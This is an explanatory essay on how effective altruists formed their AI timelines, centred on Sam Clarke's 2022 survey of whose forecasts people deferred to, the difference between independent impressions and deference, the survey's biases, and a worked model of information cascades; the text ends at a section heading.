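# How Effective Altruists Formed Their AI Timelines: The Survey Evidence

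## What AI timelines are and what it means to defer on them

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Members of the effective altruism movement try to do the most good they can with their money and working time, and many choose jobs and direct donations partly by when they expect very capable AI. In October 2022, Sam Clarke posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quote a timeline had put in the effort to form their own view, and linked to a short survey asking readers whose forecasts they relied on. Ninety-one people answered, from the EA Forum and from LessWrong, an older site about reasoning and AI that shares many writers with the forum.

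Their answers are easy to misread, because people use both "timeline" and "defer" loosely.

### What a single year leaves out

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster named Mira gives artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most or all of the work people do) a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance by 2080. Her median is 2038, and she would probably give that year if someone asked for her timeline. Another forecaster, Tom, has the same median but a narrower range, with a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2042.

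Tom and Mira both say "2038", but that date alone doesn't show how much their forecasts differ. Tom has put 80% of his probability on the seven years between 2035 and 2042. If Mira's distribution has an ordinary smooth shape, she puts about 20% there, with some 40% on earlier years and 40% on later ones. Suppose a charity is considering a training programme whose first graduates would start work in 2035. The risk that they start too late is 10% by Tom's forecast and 40% by Mira's. If AGI arrives in 2030, Mira will be a little surprised, while Tom will have to ask what was wrong with his whole picture of the subject.

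Real forecasts tend to look like Mira's, with an early peak and a long tail to the right. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works through the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AI early. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (the span from his 10% year to his 90% year) runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues that if this forecast is shortened to "four years", almost everyone will hear three to five. They will miss the 10% chance Kokotajlo gives to arrival within a year and the 10% chance he gives to a wait of more than 25 years.

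Kokotajlo could also answer the same question with 2028 or 2030, depending on whether he took it to mean the most likely year or the median. The forum post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* says most people probably mean the median, since the best-known published forecasts use it, but one reader replied that he usually thinks in terms of the most likely year, which makes his timelines sound shorter. Anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving can't use the ordinary average, because it isn't finite unless they leave those cases out.

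Forecasters also differ in what they are predicting. Some predict AGI, and others predict transformative AI, which usually means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ord uses "transformative AI" more loosely, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for that is 2038. Ege Erdil, his example of a forecaster with long timelines, has a median of 2045, but for the full automation of remote work. The seven-year gap is partly a disagreement and partly a result of forecasting different things, and we can't tell from the two medians alone how much is due to each.

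### Why the dates matter for careers and grants

Much useful work takes years to have an effect. Ord's examples include doctorates, new research fields, new organisations and advancement within a government department. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have its effect keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. For a reader who put the chance at 60%, the book would keep only 40%, and something quicker would often be the better choice. Ord also sees a reason to hurry, because fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so present work may count for more. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. In the LessWrong post *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a student considers how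 to turn a probability distribution into a plan for the next few years, including which electives to take, when superintelligence might arrive before graduation.

Timelines affect both how much grantmakers spend and what they fund. The biggest funder associated with effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The head of that grantmaking gives shorter timelines, both their own and those of "many experts", as the first reason for the urgency. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. Forecasts don't explain the whole increase, since the post also cites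 an expected wave of new donors and argues that most of the work is worth doing even if AI comes late. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explains that as the team's timelines shortened, it put more effort into finding founders for projects it wanted to exist, and closed an open call for proposals to make room.

So a mistaken timeline is expensive, and a mistake that many people share is more expensive still.

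### Three things people call deference

Hardly anyone has time to build a forecast from scratch, so the obvious alternative is to rely on someone who has. The EA Forum's topic entry *Epistemic deference* defines deference as changing one's mind because of what other people seem to think, whether or not one has looked at their reasons or been convinced by them. The definition doesn't specify how to make that change. A commenter under Clarke's post noticed that members were using the word for at least three different things: adopting another person's probability, moving one's own probability towards it, and treating it as one piece of evidence for or against the claim.

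Different meanings of "defer" can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose Priya is 90% confident that AGI will arrive by 2050, and a colleague she respects tells her 70%. She drops to 70% if she adopts the colleague's number, or to 80% if she moves halfway. But the colleague still thinks AGI by 2050 is more likely than not, and if that view rests on evidence Priya has never seen, she now has more support for the claim than before. For such cases, another comment in the thread suggests multiplying one's own odds by the other person's. Priya's odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by the colleague's 7 to 3 give 21 to 1, or about 95%.

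Priya's multiplication is sound only if her colleague's evidence is separate from hers and the colleague started from even odds. If they both got their numbers from the same report, Priya has counted the report twice. Philosophers haven't settled when, or how far, it is rational to defer. In *Deference and Uniqueness*, Meacham argues against one kind of deference principle and tries to formulate a better general one.

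A reply in the forum thread said that the EA Forum's usage was closest to the third sense, deference as evidence. Clarke conceded in the comments that the concept was even less clear in the community than it had seemed, but did not change the survey. Two respondents who wrote "Ajeya Cotra" may therefore have used her forecast in quite different ways.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

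Forum users distinguish between a person's independent impression and their all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what someone believes based on their own judgment of the evidence and arguments, setting aside what other people believe. An all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. Clarke's survey also calls an independent impression an "inside view".

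The distinction is older than the argument about timelines. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a comment on *Overcoming Bias* by a reader named Rolf Nelson, who wanted a term for each person's opinion before taking everyone else's into account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the blog's writers, suggested "independent impression".

Aaron Gertler's *EA Concepts* (2018) shows what goes wrong without it. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and Max's is 80%. Each averages his own number with whatever number he hears. Aaron speaks first, so Max moves to 70%. Then Aaron asks Max for his view, hears 70%, and moves to 65%, even though Max's 70% already included Aaron's opinion. Had Max said 80%, they would both have ended on 70%.

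The same thing can happen with a date. Suppose Lena's own reading of the evidence gives a median of 2045, but three forecasters she trusts say 2033, so she settles on 2038 as her all-things-considered view. The usual advice on the forum is to plan her career around 2038 but be ready to tell people 2045, or at least say which of the two she is giving. If she just says "2038" and one of the three forecasters takes that as fresh support for an early date, he is partly counting his own forecast twice.

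In practice, the two are not always easy to tell apart. When LessWrong users discussed a version of the distinction in 2009, the economist Robin Hanson asked how it applied to something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia, compared with something another person vaguely remembered looking up long ago. Most of what anyone knows about AI progress is second-hand in one of these ways.

### Why being persuaded does not count

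The EA Forum defines deference as a response to the fact that somebody holds a belief, rather than to their argument for it. A reader who works through Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines and is convinced by the argument has formed an independent impression, even though every step of it came from Cotra. Clarke wrote in the comments that people don't have to form their independent impressions in isolation, and that they should take in others' arguments as far as they find them convincing. A reader who skips the report and settles on the same year because Cotra seems to have thought hardest about the question is deferring.

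The distinction makes sense because the first reader had a chance to catch a mistake in the report and the second did not. But "independent" is a slightly misleading word. A thousand people could study the same argument, find it persuasive and each report an independent impression, yet all be wrong in the same direction because they missed the same flaw. Their impressions are independent of Cotra's reputation but not of one another, since they all rest on the same argument.

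People are also poor judges of whether they are deferring. One commenter on Clarke's post warned that when someone gives technical reasons for a timeline, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The reasons are also filtered, since a speaker who knew the counterarguments might not have offered them. Clarke admitted to having done "something like this loads".

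It is even harder to tell from the outside whether someone has deferred. Ord mentions an illustrative AGI distribution used by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel reproduced it in his own post and wrote that it pretty much represented his own uncertainty. The graph would be the same whether Patel already had that shape in mind, was persuaded by Todd's case, or borrowed a sensible-looking curve from someone he trusts.

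Clarke's remedy was for people to say how they got their number, but one of the example answers in the post falls between independent judgement and deference. The imagined speaker has put their own figures into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept all of the report's assumptions. This relies partly on their own judgement and partly on trust in the report, so a survey respondent in that position could fairly have written either "myself" or "Cotra".

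### Who the forecasters are

These are the people and bodies that matter most for reading the survey's results.

- Ajeya Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 as a research analyst, according to Open Philanthropy's profile of her, and wrote the 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, which forecasts transformative AI from estimates of the computation needed to train it. She now works on loss-of-control risks at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
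- Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, as the Berkman Klein Center's profile records.
- Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He later advised the US government on AI safety, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.
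- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. He also suggested the survey to Clarke.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, and has argued for some two decades that AI smarter than people could destroy humanity.
- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It spent most of its history on the technical problem of keeping such AI safe and now campaigns to stop anyone building it.
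- Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded AI safety since 2015. It has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion across all causes, by the count of Coefficient Giving (2025).
- Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probability forecasts, which it combines into a community estimate. It is the only name here that stands for a crowd, and members of the crowd may have read the other seven.

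## The 2022 survey of whose forecasts people relied on

In October 2022, 91 people took a survey that asked them to write down whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Those who relied on their own judgement could write "inside view". *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the results on 30 March 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and many people then rethought what they expected from AI, so some respondents may have trusted different forecasters by the time the results were published.

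### Two answers well ahead of the rest

The most common answers were "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often, or more, as anyone below them. Many other names came up less often, some from only one respondent.

The exact counts appear only in charts, for which McCaffary published the code in *AI timelines deference*. The written summary gives ratios, which, multiplied together, imply that Cotra's name came up at least about four times as often as a typical name in the tail. Clarke counted Metaculus as part of the tail but admitted that it didn't quite belong there.

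A respondent who wrote "inside view" first and Cotra second added one to each total, so the two leading answers don't divide respondents into those who thought for themselves and those who deferred. As a hypothetical example, if 60 of the 91 respondents had written "inside view" and 55 had written "Cotra", at least 24 must have written both.

A simple count also treats first and third choices as equal. To see whether that mattered, Clarke and McCaffary gave each name three points for every first place, two for every second and one for every third. Suppose three people give the rankings Ana, Ben, Chloe; Ana, Dev, Chloe; and Ben, Dev, Chloe. Chloe has the most mentions, with three to two for each of the others, but the fewest points, with three to Ana's six, Ben's five and Dev's four.

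| Forecaster | First places | Second places | Third places | Mentions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Dev | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Chloe ranks first by mentions but last by points. The order of the real answers changed only a little between the two measures. "Inside view" and Cotra kept their lead, and the same four people stayed in the middle. So Cotra didn't do well merely because people needed a familiar name to fill the last blank.

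Points are still a crude measure of influence. Half of each person's points go to their first choice, a third to their second and a sixth to their third. Someone who takes nearly their whole forecast from Cotra and barely uses two others therefore gives out the same points as someone who averages three forecasts equally. Clarke lists this among the survey's limitations. Clarke and McCaffary didn't try any other scoring because mentions and points seemed to them the most natural choices.

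The form also had no place for respondents to explain why they deferred to the people they named, which a LessWrong reader asked about. Respondents didn't give their own dates either, so nobody can check whether those who named Cotra held a forecast close to hers. Her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040 by October 2022, and respondents could have been relying on either date or on a vague memory of both.

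### Grouping people who think alike

Six answers were popular, but Clarke and McCaffary thought some of the people named were working from the same assumptions, so they drew a second set of charts with the answers in five groups. The "Open Philanthropy cluster" combined Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report, and the "MIRI cluster" combined MIRI and Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo and "inside view" each had their own group, and the fifth group held everyone else.

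McCaffary explains that some people had written the same report together or had repeatedly expressed similar views in public, and describes the Open Philanthropy and MIRI clusters as influential but "ideologically different". That is reasonable evidence that people within a cluster agreed, but it doesn't show how they came to agree, since colleagues can copy one another or each find the same argument sound. The group names also don't necessarily show where people worked. Christiano was running his own research organisation in 2022, and Clarke says in a footnote that the label "Open Philanthropy" makes no substantive claim.

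Even without the counts, we can work out that the Open Philanthropy cluster drew at least about twice as many mentions as the MIRI cluster. Cotra alone had at least twice as many as Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky and Christiano added more to the Open Philanthropy total than "MIRI", one of the less common answers, could have added to the MIRI total.

But these figures count mentions, and the number of people behind them could be much smaller. Clarke notes that a chart splitting the clusters into their members contained nothing that wasn't in the other charts, which suggests that each cluster's total is the sum of its members' totals. If so, a respondent who wrote Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was counted three times. Sixty mentions of a cluster could come from 60 people who each named one member, which would mean that most of the sample gave it some weight, or from 20 people who each named three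 members and nobody else, which would mean that a minority relied on it entirely.

People in separate clusters may also have had similar dates in mind. In a 2022 forum comment, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Cotra's median guess put AGI 18 years away (2040), and that the last MIRI person he had talked to about it had said 14 years (2036). That gap is small for AGI forecasts, and Bensinger called the two camps "super close" on timelines. He expected a much bigger difference between effective altruists who work on animal welfare and those who work on AI risk. One conversation is weak evidence about a whole organisation, and he added that plenty of individuals had medians outside that four-year range. If he was broadly right, a respondent could have switched from relying on Cotra's forecast to relying on MIRI's and hardly changed their date.

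People within a cluster can disagree just as much. The year before, Bensinger had run his own survey asking how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did things their deployers didn't want. Four Open Philanthropy staff answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. They may have been closer on dates, which the question didn't cover, but it would be rash to assume they agreed because they shared an employer.

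Kokotajlo's forecast was much further from the others. One survey respondent later recalled his figure as five or seven years, against Cotra's 2040 or 2050. Anyone who relied on his date would have planned very differently, but his forecast may not have been fully independent of Cotra's work. Another forum user remembers a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said that he stood on her shoulders. Two forecasters who start from the same model can end up decades apart because they disagree about one input, and an error in the model would still affect both forecasts.

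### Who answered, and what they had just read

The 91 respondents volunteered, so the results have no calculable margin of error. In a random sample of 91 forum users, a result of 50% would have had a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Clarke warns that the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone everyone who discusses AI timelines or makes decisions based on them.

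We can only guess which way the sample leaned. Clarke advertised the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. The post's complaint about timelines adopted from other people might have attracted readers who had worked out their own and wanted to be counted. It might equally have attracted readers who recognised themselves in the complaint and didn't mind admitting it. Both groups differ from people who heard "2040" at a conference, adopted it and never wondered where it came from.

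The survey may have another bias, which Clarke doesn't list. A footnote to the same post gives three examples of how to be open about deferring. One imagined speaker has used the Bio Anchors framework, another defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, and the last has no idea who to trust. Cotra is the only forecaster named in the examples. People filling in three blanks in about 30 seconds tend to write what comes to mind, and some of them had just read her name. This may have enlarged her lead, but it probably didn't create it, since her report was already well known and many readers skip footnotes.

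The form also couldn't record whose forecasts pushed respondents toward the opposite view. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on the post, called this "anti-deference". His example was that when a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says current methods can't produce AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people may become more confident that AGI is close. Miller thought whole fields were treated similarly, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology. Even a varied list of trusted forecasters wouldn't show whether a community had screened out everyone who expected AGI late.

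### What "inside view" could mean on the form

"Inside view" was one of the two most popular answers, so interpreting the survey depends heavily on what respondents meant by it. Clarke concedes that the boundary between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, and that respondents may have drawn it in different places. Someone who spent an afternoon with the Bio Anchors spreadsheet might write "inside view", while someone who spent a month on the report and checked half its inputs might still write "Cotra" because the framework was hers.

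*Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (Nanda, 2022) used AI timelines as the example of a question on which forming a view without any deference is "wildly impractical". A full answer would draw on economics, computer hardware, deep learning, the financing of technology companies and international relations, and Nanda guessed that no one in the world was close to being an expert in all of them. Nanda suggested treating inside views as a matter of degree instead. Someone starts with one large claim they can't assess, breaks it into smaller claims, and then breaks those down further. At every stage, they still have to take some claims on trust.

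The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he had an inside view on Bio Anchors as a way of predicting timelines, but had never looked into the data for Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip, and deferred to others on that. Most people would still let him answer "inside view". Hardware trends are fairly easy to measure, and an error in them would probably come to light. The more speculative step in Bio Anchors is estimating how much computation a transformative AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. A respondent who carefully checked the chip prices but took that step on trust would have thought less than Shah about the part of the forecast that matters most.

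One person who forecasts AI for a living described the same trouble in an EA Forum comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*. They gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They usually state numbers close to what they would believe without deferring, to avoid chains of deference. Including deference would make their distribution a bit wider and its median a little later. But they found it hard to fully separate their own views from others', because their views had grown out of conversations with a wide range of people. Since a forecaster who deliberately tries to do this can't fully succeed, we shouldn't expect much precision from a 30-second form.

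The vagueness can inflate Cotra's total as well as the total for "inside view". Readers convinced by her argument weren't deferring in the forum's sense, but they might naturally have written her name. Some of the answers that look like deference to Cotra could therefore be independent impressions.

### Reasons to overstate one's independence

Clarke suspected that people overstated how much they relied on their own views, because "it's cool to say you have inside views". That would bias the results in one direction, whereas errors from a vague boundary alone might roughly cancel out. A commenter, jtm, agreed and thought anonymity wouldn't remove the problem, since people who admire independent thinking may avoid admitting, even to themselves, that they haven't done much of it. jtm suggested that a more accurate title for the results might be "Who do people claim to defer to?"

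Other forum posts also suggest that users felt this pressure. Nanda thought people often "wildly overrate" inside views, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, and listed some unhealthy beliefs that accompanied this. One was that ever deferring to anyone on anything is a failure. Another was that everyone else seemed so confident that they must all have excellent inside views, so forming one must be easy. A newcomer to AI safety wrote of feeling "low-status" for not having inside views on the causes they had chosen.

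One respondent described how they had formed their views in a comment under the LessWrong copy of the results. They couldn't remember whether they had written "inside view", but thought they might have. They said they actually had "confusion and disagreements with others' methods for forecasting", an unprincipled way of weighing other people's forecasts, and some strong intuitions about AI progress, which they had picked up at least as much from the people around them as from evidence. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" to them, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they had come across them for the first time. Seeing the results made them more worried, because the people around them turned out to be deferring to the same few forecasters.

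This is one person's memory, months later, just after reading a post about deference, and people who were comfortable with their answers had less reason to comment. But it describes a process that the form couldn't have detected. The respondent had picked up Cotra's date from friends and colleagues, as the sort of number that reasonable people seemed to believe. They had never decided to defer to her, so they weren't hiding their deference when they filled in the form.

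The popularity of "inside view" is decent evidence that many of the forum users who answered had engaged with the question, or at least thought they should have, but weak evidence that they had judged the main assumptions for themselves. If jtm is right, fewer had done so than the chart suggests, though nobody knows how many fewer.

### Technical reasons as disguised testimony

A respondent can be honest and still be wrong about where their view came from. Emrik, a commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, called technical reasons "disguised testimonial evidence" when listeners accept them out of trust in the speaker. Emrik explained that listeners can consider the pattern a speaker points to, taking into account how they came to hear of it, or they can move towards the speaker's opinion and believe, because of the technical detail, that they have done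 some analysis.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher tells Hana that AGI is twelve years away because the computation used in the largest training runs keeps growing several times over each year. A month later she reads that the growth has halved, and she still says twelve years. Unless she has some other reason for the date, she believed it because she trusted the researcher, not because of the growth rate.

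In Emrik's version of this test, a real model of a subject has several parts that depend on facts about the world, so the forecast would change if one of those facts changed. Applying the same test would improve a survey, which could ask "What would you have to learn to move your median by five years?" Respondents who rely on someone else's forecast would find that harder to answer than "Whom do you defer to?", though a well-read one could still repeat somebody else's list.

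Who chooses to study a question also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Emrik compared AI forecasting with the philosophy of religion, where 70% of specialists accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already believe in God are probably more likely to choose that specialism. Newcomers who want to know when transformative AI will arrive naturally ask the people who have thought about it longest, many of whom entered the field because they already expected it to matter within their lifetimes. Those people may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the same number of people had come to the question without an opinion.

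In the same thread, Emrik described moving towards later dates after reading Matthew Barnett, who argues that economic pressures favour many narrow AI services over one general system. Emrik had also moved towards earlier dates after noticing some potential quick improvements in AI and hearing several people, including Yudkowsky, say that AI was coming soon. Emrik was inferring those people's reasons. Emrik could honestly have answered "Barnett", "Yudkowsky" and "inside view" on the survey form, but no order of the three would have shown that some had moved Emrik's timelines later and others earlier.

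A useful test of whether people deferred is whether they understood enough to notice a serious mistake. Shah had studied the structure of Bio Anchors and probably could have noticed one, but Hana could not. Emrik thought technical evidence was nearly always testimony to some degree, and usually to a "damning" degree. That is too sweeping to help much with the survey, because it would make almost everyone's view deferential, including Shah's.

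### The sources that few people named

Clarke had expected fewer people to write "inside view" and wondered whether having so many was good for the community. Clarke had also expected people to rely more on Metaculus and on the surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, and was glad they hadn't.

Clarke's doubts about Metaculus came from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who gave the site's AI forecasts little weight. Lifland argued that the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions and combines the views of anyone who opens an account. He guessed that fewer than one in five of the people forecasting AI there had done as much work as it takes to read one long report on AI risk. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, so he wasn't a neutral judge of a rival source of forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that averaged published forecasts,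 weighed the sources differently and gave Metaculus more weight than Cotra.

The objection to the expert surveys is that many researchers' answers contradict each other. In the first survey, from 2016, researchers gave very different dates for machines that could do every task better than people and for the full automation of human labour, though the two should arrive close together. Clarke and Lifland took this as a sign that most researchers hadn't thought hard about the question, which their jobs don't require them to do.

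A reader asked Lifland what survey result would change his mind. Lifland put the chance of something like AGI by 2100 at 80%, if no catastrophe came first, and said he would drop to 70% only if researchers gave a reasonably consistent answer of about 25%, or a still-inconsistent one of about 10%. His teammate Misha Yagudin gave more weight to researchers' views. He said he had moved somewhat away from short timelines because of a survey of people who work on language technology, in which only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve every important practical problem in their field this century.

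Respondents therefore had respectable reasons to leave both sources off the form, but we don't know how many had those reasons in mind. Clarke asked *whom* people deferred to, and a person is a more natural answer to that than a website or a survey of several hundred people. Some respondents did name a report, an organisation or Metaculus, so the wording didn't rule out such answers, but it may have made them less common.

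Clarke was also surprised by how many different people respondents named. A long tail of sources gives a community some protection against one forecaster's mistakes, but Clarke suspected that some people in the tail deferred to people in the big clusters. Suppose a respondent listed three friends from a local AI safety group. One friend uses Cotra's median, another has adjusted Bio Anchors slightly, and the third heard a date from the first. The chart would show three names and no reliance on Cotra, even though everything the respondent believed about timelines came from her work. But a little-known person named by only two respondents might also have done months of original work.

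Finding out would require asking the people in the tail whom they relied on, then asking the people they named, and following each chain until it reached someone who had done their own analysis. Emrik had hoped the survey would reveal "deference cycles", in which two people rely on each other. Because the published answers are anonymous, nobody can use them to trace chains or cycles.

Clarke also thought that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than expected. This would help if they had found a mistake in the prevailing view, but someone who was confident and wrong could shift beliefs just as much.

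### A before-and-after survey

Most of these problems come from asking people to report their own deference. Another commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, aaron_mai, proposed observing it instead. A researcher would ask participants how likely some claim was, show them another person's estimate, and ask again. The other person could be an expert on the subject, a professor in an unrelated field, or a layperson from inside or outside effective altruism.

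Suppose Nadia gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2040, and the researcher then shows her someone else's estimate of 20%. She stays at 40% if she ignores it, and goes to 20% if she adopts it, to 30% if she moves halfway, or to about 14% if she multiplies the odds as Priya did. The researcher can tell from her new estimate which of these she did, but couldn't have told from Clarke's form, where Nadia could only write down the other person's name.

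Varying the source would be at least as informative. If one group hears that the 20% came from Cotra and another that it came from a professor of chemistry, any difference in how far the groups move their estimates would measure how much they trust Cotra on this question. Participants wouldn't have to know how much they trust her, or be willing to say.

aaron_mai wanted to compare people's answers with the ideal of multiplying the odds, but noted that this ideal applies most clearly to people who haven't already received evidence about the claim. Few forum users are that new to the question of when AGI will arrive. Someone whose 40% already takes Cotra's forecast into account would be right not to change it on hearing the forecast again, and a careless researcher would mistake that for stubbornness. Asking about a more obscure claim would avoid the problem, but people might defer differently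 on a subject they hadn't been arguing about for years. aaron_mai thought a survey like this would be neither hard nor expensive to run, but had little confidence in that guess.

With a small change, the same design could test for disguised testimony. Every participant would read the same technical argument for an early date, with Cotra's name on half the copies and no name on the rest. If people are judging the argument, both groups should change their forecasts by similar amounts. A modest gap wouldn't be a sign of disguised testimony, since a careful reader has some reason to trust Cotra not to have left out an obvious objection. A large gap would suggest that many "inside views" depend on whose argument it was. But a single session couldn't reproduce what the LessWrong respondent described, absorbing a group's dates by spending time with the people who held them.

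## The case that the consensus rests on a few people

The post that advertised Clarke's survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, is only a few hundred words long and contains an argument but no data. The argument runs like this:

1. Few of the people who quote AI timelines have formed an independent impression.
2. People who give a number seldom add how they reached it.
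3. Listeners therefore treat each number as an independent impression and adjust their own views to it.
4. In fact, everything the community knows about timelines comes from the same few people. Clarke's figure was "(e.g.) ten".

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that listeners mistake repetition for independent agreement. Suppose Omar hears "2040" from six colleagues. If he knows that all six took it from Cotra, he has learned Cotra's date and that six people trust her, and he can weigh both sensibly. He goes wrong only if he thinks six people have looked into the question and agreed. He can easily make that mistake if his colleagues don't name their source, but he could still guess where the number came from. Clarke only suspected that people were making the mistake, and the survey didn't ask about it.

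Clarke worried mainly about overconfidence, meaning timelines that are too resilient. People who overestimate how much evidence they have will change their timelines too little when new evidence arrives. The community as a whole could come to believe it had more or less settled the question because its members kept hearing the same views.

Clarke also expected the people who talk to each other most to form subgroups that settle on similar dates without good reason. Suppose the members of a reading group start with dates between 2032 and 2064, and at each meeting everyone moves halfway to the group's average. After four meetings, the 32-year range has shrunk to two years, although nobody has brought new evidence and the average has not changed. Another group could agree just as closely on a different date. Clarke conceded in a footnote that this isn't always bad, because people tend to work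 in groups and somebody should be doing serious work on each of several assumptions about timelines.

The remaining harm is that people keep deferring in faulty ways because nobody talks about how they defer. Someone who said "I'm going by Cotra, so 2050" in late 2022 would soon have met a listener who knew she had moved to 2040. Someone who just said "2050" might have kept saying it for years.

### Asking for reasons and getting none

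One commenter on the post had spent the previous year trying to find out where people's timelines came from. People didn't volunteer whom they were deferring to, and didn't name anyone when asked. Some said they had "just heard a lot of people saying this", which the commenter thought was worse. The commenter wanted to know where to start among the Metaculus forecasts and dozens of posts, but hardly anyone would even suggest a website.

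In 2018, the same commenter traced one forecast, at least in part, to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to pass some threshold (the commenter no longer remembered which). When asked why, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter tracked down a couple of those smart people, who said that other smart people they knew were saying it, and that it came from Hassabis.

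Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later. Anyone who had believed the dozen would have been correct for a poor reason, and more confident than one man's opinion could justify. This qualifies Clarke's argument, because a consensus that rests on very few people can still be accurate if they are the right people.

This is one person's account, mostly of online conversations, where people leave questions unanswered for many reasons. The commenter suspected that many found such exchanges too slow and tedious to be worth the time. The account supports Clarke's claim that people don't explain their numbers, but we can't tell from it how common that was.

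### How a cascade forms

Another comment in the thread warned that a high-trust community whose members often update on each other's opinions risks "information cascades and double-counting of evidence". These two failures lead people to different beliefs.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice is the same whatever their private evidence.

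Suppose, for example, that four people must each announce whether AGI will come "early" or "late". The two are equally likely at the outset. Each has done a little research, which points to the right answer two times in three.

Ines goes first and announces what her research suggests. Jonah goes next. If his research agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two findings cancel out, and he flips a coin.

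Suppose Ines and Jonah both say "early", but Keiko's research points to "late". Ines's answer reveals her finding, which makes the odds 2 to 1 for "early". Jonah's answer is weaker evidence, because he may have flipped a coin. If AGI is coming early, the chance that he agrees with Ines is 5/6: a 2/3 chance that his research pointed that way, plus half of the remaining 1/3. If AGI is coming late, the chance is 2/3: a 1/3 chance that his research misled him, plus half of the remaining 2/3. His answer therefore multiplies the odds by 5/4 (5/6 divided by 2/3), which brings them to 5 to 2. Keiko's finding halves them, to 5 to 4. "Early" is still more likely, at 56%, so she says "early" despite her own research.

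Luis, who goes fourth, knows that Keiko would have said "early" whatever she had found. He learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him. A hundred people could say "early" in a row, and their combined answers would still justify odds of only 5 to 2, or 71%.

A cascade can also start on the wrong answer. If AGI really is coming early, the chances after two people are:

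- 5/9 that both say "early" (2/3 × 5/6), which starts a correct cascade
- 2/9 that both say "late" (1/3 × 2/3), which starts a wrong one
- 2/9 that they disagree, in which case their findings cancel out and the next person starts afresh

Since every fresh start has the same chances, correct cascades outnumber wrong ones 5 to 2, and the group ends up wrong 2 times in 7, or about 29% of the time. One person working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching everyone else barely helps. If 91 people had instead shared their research and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

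The exact figure depends on how people break ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of work, uses a version in which people facing a tie follow their own evidence. The group is then wrong one time in five.

### Why a strict cascade fits the forum badly

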